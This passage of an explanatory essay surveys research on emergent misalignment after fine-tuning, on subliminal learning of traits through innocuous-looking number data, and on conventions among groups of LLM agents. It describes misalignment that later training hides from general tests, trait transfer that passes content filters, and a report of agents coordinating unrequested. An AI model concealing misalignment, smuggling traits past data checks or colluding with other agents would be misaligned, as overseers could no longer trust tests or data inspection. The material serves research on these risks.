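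Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the effect is mysterious or a change of persona. For 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully, they measured how far the model's internal vector, before fine-tuning, lay from the average vector of the training requests. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance grew.

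Li and colleagues correlated averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt. Distance also can't show whether training will cause misalignment, because a model trained on secure answers to the same coding requests would have the same distances and no misalignment. The method predicts where a known effect will be strongest, which is useful but narrower than the title implies.

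To test the persona account, Li and colleagues instructed four ordinary models to behave maliciously. They found almost no relation between distance and malice on average (−0.08), but the values for individual models ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. The two accounts are compatible, since a persona feature could be more active on prompts that resemble the training data.

#### The same content with different effects

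Li and colleagues also rewrote training data without changing its content. They turned bad medical advice into code that returned the same advice, and flawed code into advice on programming. Misalignment was lower with the code versions for every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the features behind misalignment (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They found stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did.

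The effect of the data therefore depends on its format, what the user appears to have asked for and what the model has already learned. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on examples of code can change its answers on any subject. Fine-tuning only made malicious answers more likely, since the model could already produce them, but it was surprising that flawed code had this effect.

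Testing may not reveal misalignment that remains after benign training. Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples fully suppressed misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports very quick recoveries at first, but attributes them largely to differences in answer length in the training data. When the researchers matched the lengths, the models could again switch between misaligned and aligned behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which later benign training hid misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training context.

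### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an even less obvious effect in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. A program discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
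3. They fine-tuned a "student", which was another copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without telling it about the animal.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after. The effect depended heavily on Qwen's standard system message, which was used in training. When the test omitted that message, the trained model mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers.

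#### How numbers can carry a preference

A simplified example shows how this is possible. Let h be a single number, and let w be 0.2 for the token "7", −0.2 for "3", 3 for "owl" and 0 for "cat". Suppose the instruction to love owls raises the teacher's h by 1 in every context. When the teacher writes numbers, the odds of "7" against "3" rise by a factor of e⁰·⁴, or about 1.5. A student with the same values of w can match this change by raising its own h by 1. Doing so also multiplies its odds of answering "owl" instead of "cat" by e³, or about 20, although its training data never mentioned animals.

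In a different model, "7" and "owl" might have unrelated values of w, and learning to write "7" more often would not affect how often the model writes "owl". A shared base model therefore makes the transfer much stronger.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in real models. The instruction given to the teacher shifted the teacher's internal vectors in a consistent direction, and the student's vectors moved in nearly the same direction during training. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. They also added the direction for each of 16 animals to an ordinary model. The more often this made the model name the animal, the more often a student acquired the preference, with a rank correlation of 0.75.

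#### What the student and teacher must share

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a student model can pick up a teacher's preference for an animal from numbers the teacher wrote, even when the two models start from different weights. The effect is usually far weaker in that case, and early results had suggested that it required the same starting weights. They trained many students with different settings and counted the runs in which a student was more likely to name the animal than every control student was. The control students were trained on numbers from a teacher with no added preference.

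| Relation between teacher and student | Runs that exceeded every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights instead of all of them, because the effect disappeared when they trained every weight. But Tang and colleagues observed it when training every weight of a model with 160 million parameters, so LoRA is not necessary. Both studies found that the effect depends heavily on the training settings.

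The signal can be simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often each number appeared. This preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in earlier work. Other models must therefore depend more on the order of the numbers or on the prompts they answer.

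A person who inspected the training file would find nothing about animals, and a filter for forbidden content would pass every line. But the numbers carry information about the teacher's instruction, because the instruction changed which numbers the teacher generated. The student's new preference therefore doesn't violate the data processing inequality. The same file can give one model a strong preference and leave another almost unchanged, so nobody can determine what behaviour training data makes available by reading the data alone.

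Testing the student only for the teacher's trait can also miss part of the effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training often makes related traits more likely too, such as a preference for a colour similar to the teacher's favourite.

### Conventions among agents

Some patterns appear only when several agents interact. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention that the agent belonged to a group.

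Every group of 24 agents settled on a single letter. With three of the four models tested, they did so by "population round" 15, where each round covers many pairings across the group. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. An older mathematical model of the naming game predicts this agreement.

It was harder to explain why some letters won much more often than others. If the agents had treated all letters alike, each should have won about equally often. Two of the four models already favoured certain letters on the first move. The other two, Llama-2-70b-Chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no significant preference then, but their groups still favoured particular letters.

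To find the cause, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 trials, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time on its first move, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. It chose M an average of 48.7% of the time on its second move and 56.3% on its third, and the groups went on to favour M.

The bias came from how agents responded to certain histories. After an agent played M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, it chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the letters were swapped, it chose Q next only 45.1% of the time. If agents had no preference between the letters, the two rates would have been the same.

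Each agent had the asymmetry from the start, so the group did not acquire something its members lacked, but a test with an empty memory could not detect it. The pattern follows from the model, the prompt and the rules for pairing agents. With two letters and a memory of five interactions, an agent has only 4⁵ = 1,024 possible full memories, so a researcher could test them all. With ten letters there are 100⁵, or ten billion, and running the group is far easier than testing every memory.

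Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a group's convention could be overturned by adding agents that always chose the other letter. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. In one model, the group abandoned its weaker convention without any added agents. Tests of a single agent with no history would not have revealed these thresholds.

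Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that developers underestimate both the abilities and the risks of agents because they study models in isolation. The paper proposes mechanisms and reports no experiments, but no experiment is needed to show that an agent without web access can still receive information from the web if it can exchange messages with an agent that has access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had coordinated in ways nobody had requested.

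### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers distinguish two meanings of emergence, which are easy to confuse when interpreting these findings. A pattern is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules but can be derived only by running the system step by step. A pattern is strongly emergent if nobody could derive it even with complete knowledge of the parts and rules and unlimited computing time.

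None of the evidence supports strong emergence. On the causal reading, anyone who recorded everything that went into a run could repeat the calculation and get the same output. Doing so would derive the output from the program and its inputs, so the output can't be strongly emergent from them. The same is true of a group of agents, because the software that pairs them is also a program.

Several of the findings may not even be weakly emergent, because researchers have found shortcuts for predicting them. The chance of success at each step predicts when ten-step tasks become feasible. Adding a direction to an ordinary model gives a good indication of which animal preferences will transfer, without training a student model. Which of ten letters wins in a group is a better candidate for weak emergence, since nobody has a practical way to predict it without simulating the group, though an undiscovered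 shortcut may exist.

Unpredictable behaviour can still be strictly bounded, as with a fair coin toss, which has only two possible results. Predictable behaviour can also be unbounded, and a program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on would never run out of new numbers. Showing that an agent has exceeded a bound requires stating which outputs the bound excludes and then observing one of them. If software accepts only ten letters, agents using it cannot adopt an eleventh as their convention, however much they interact. A developer who infers a limit from reading the training data, or from testing smaller models or single agents, cannot be sure that it will hold.
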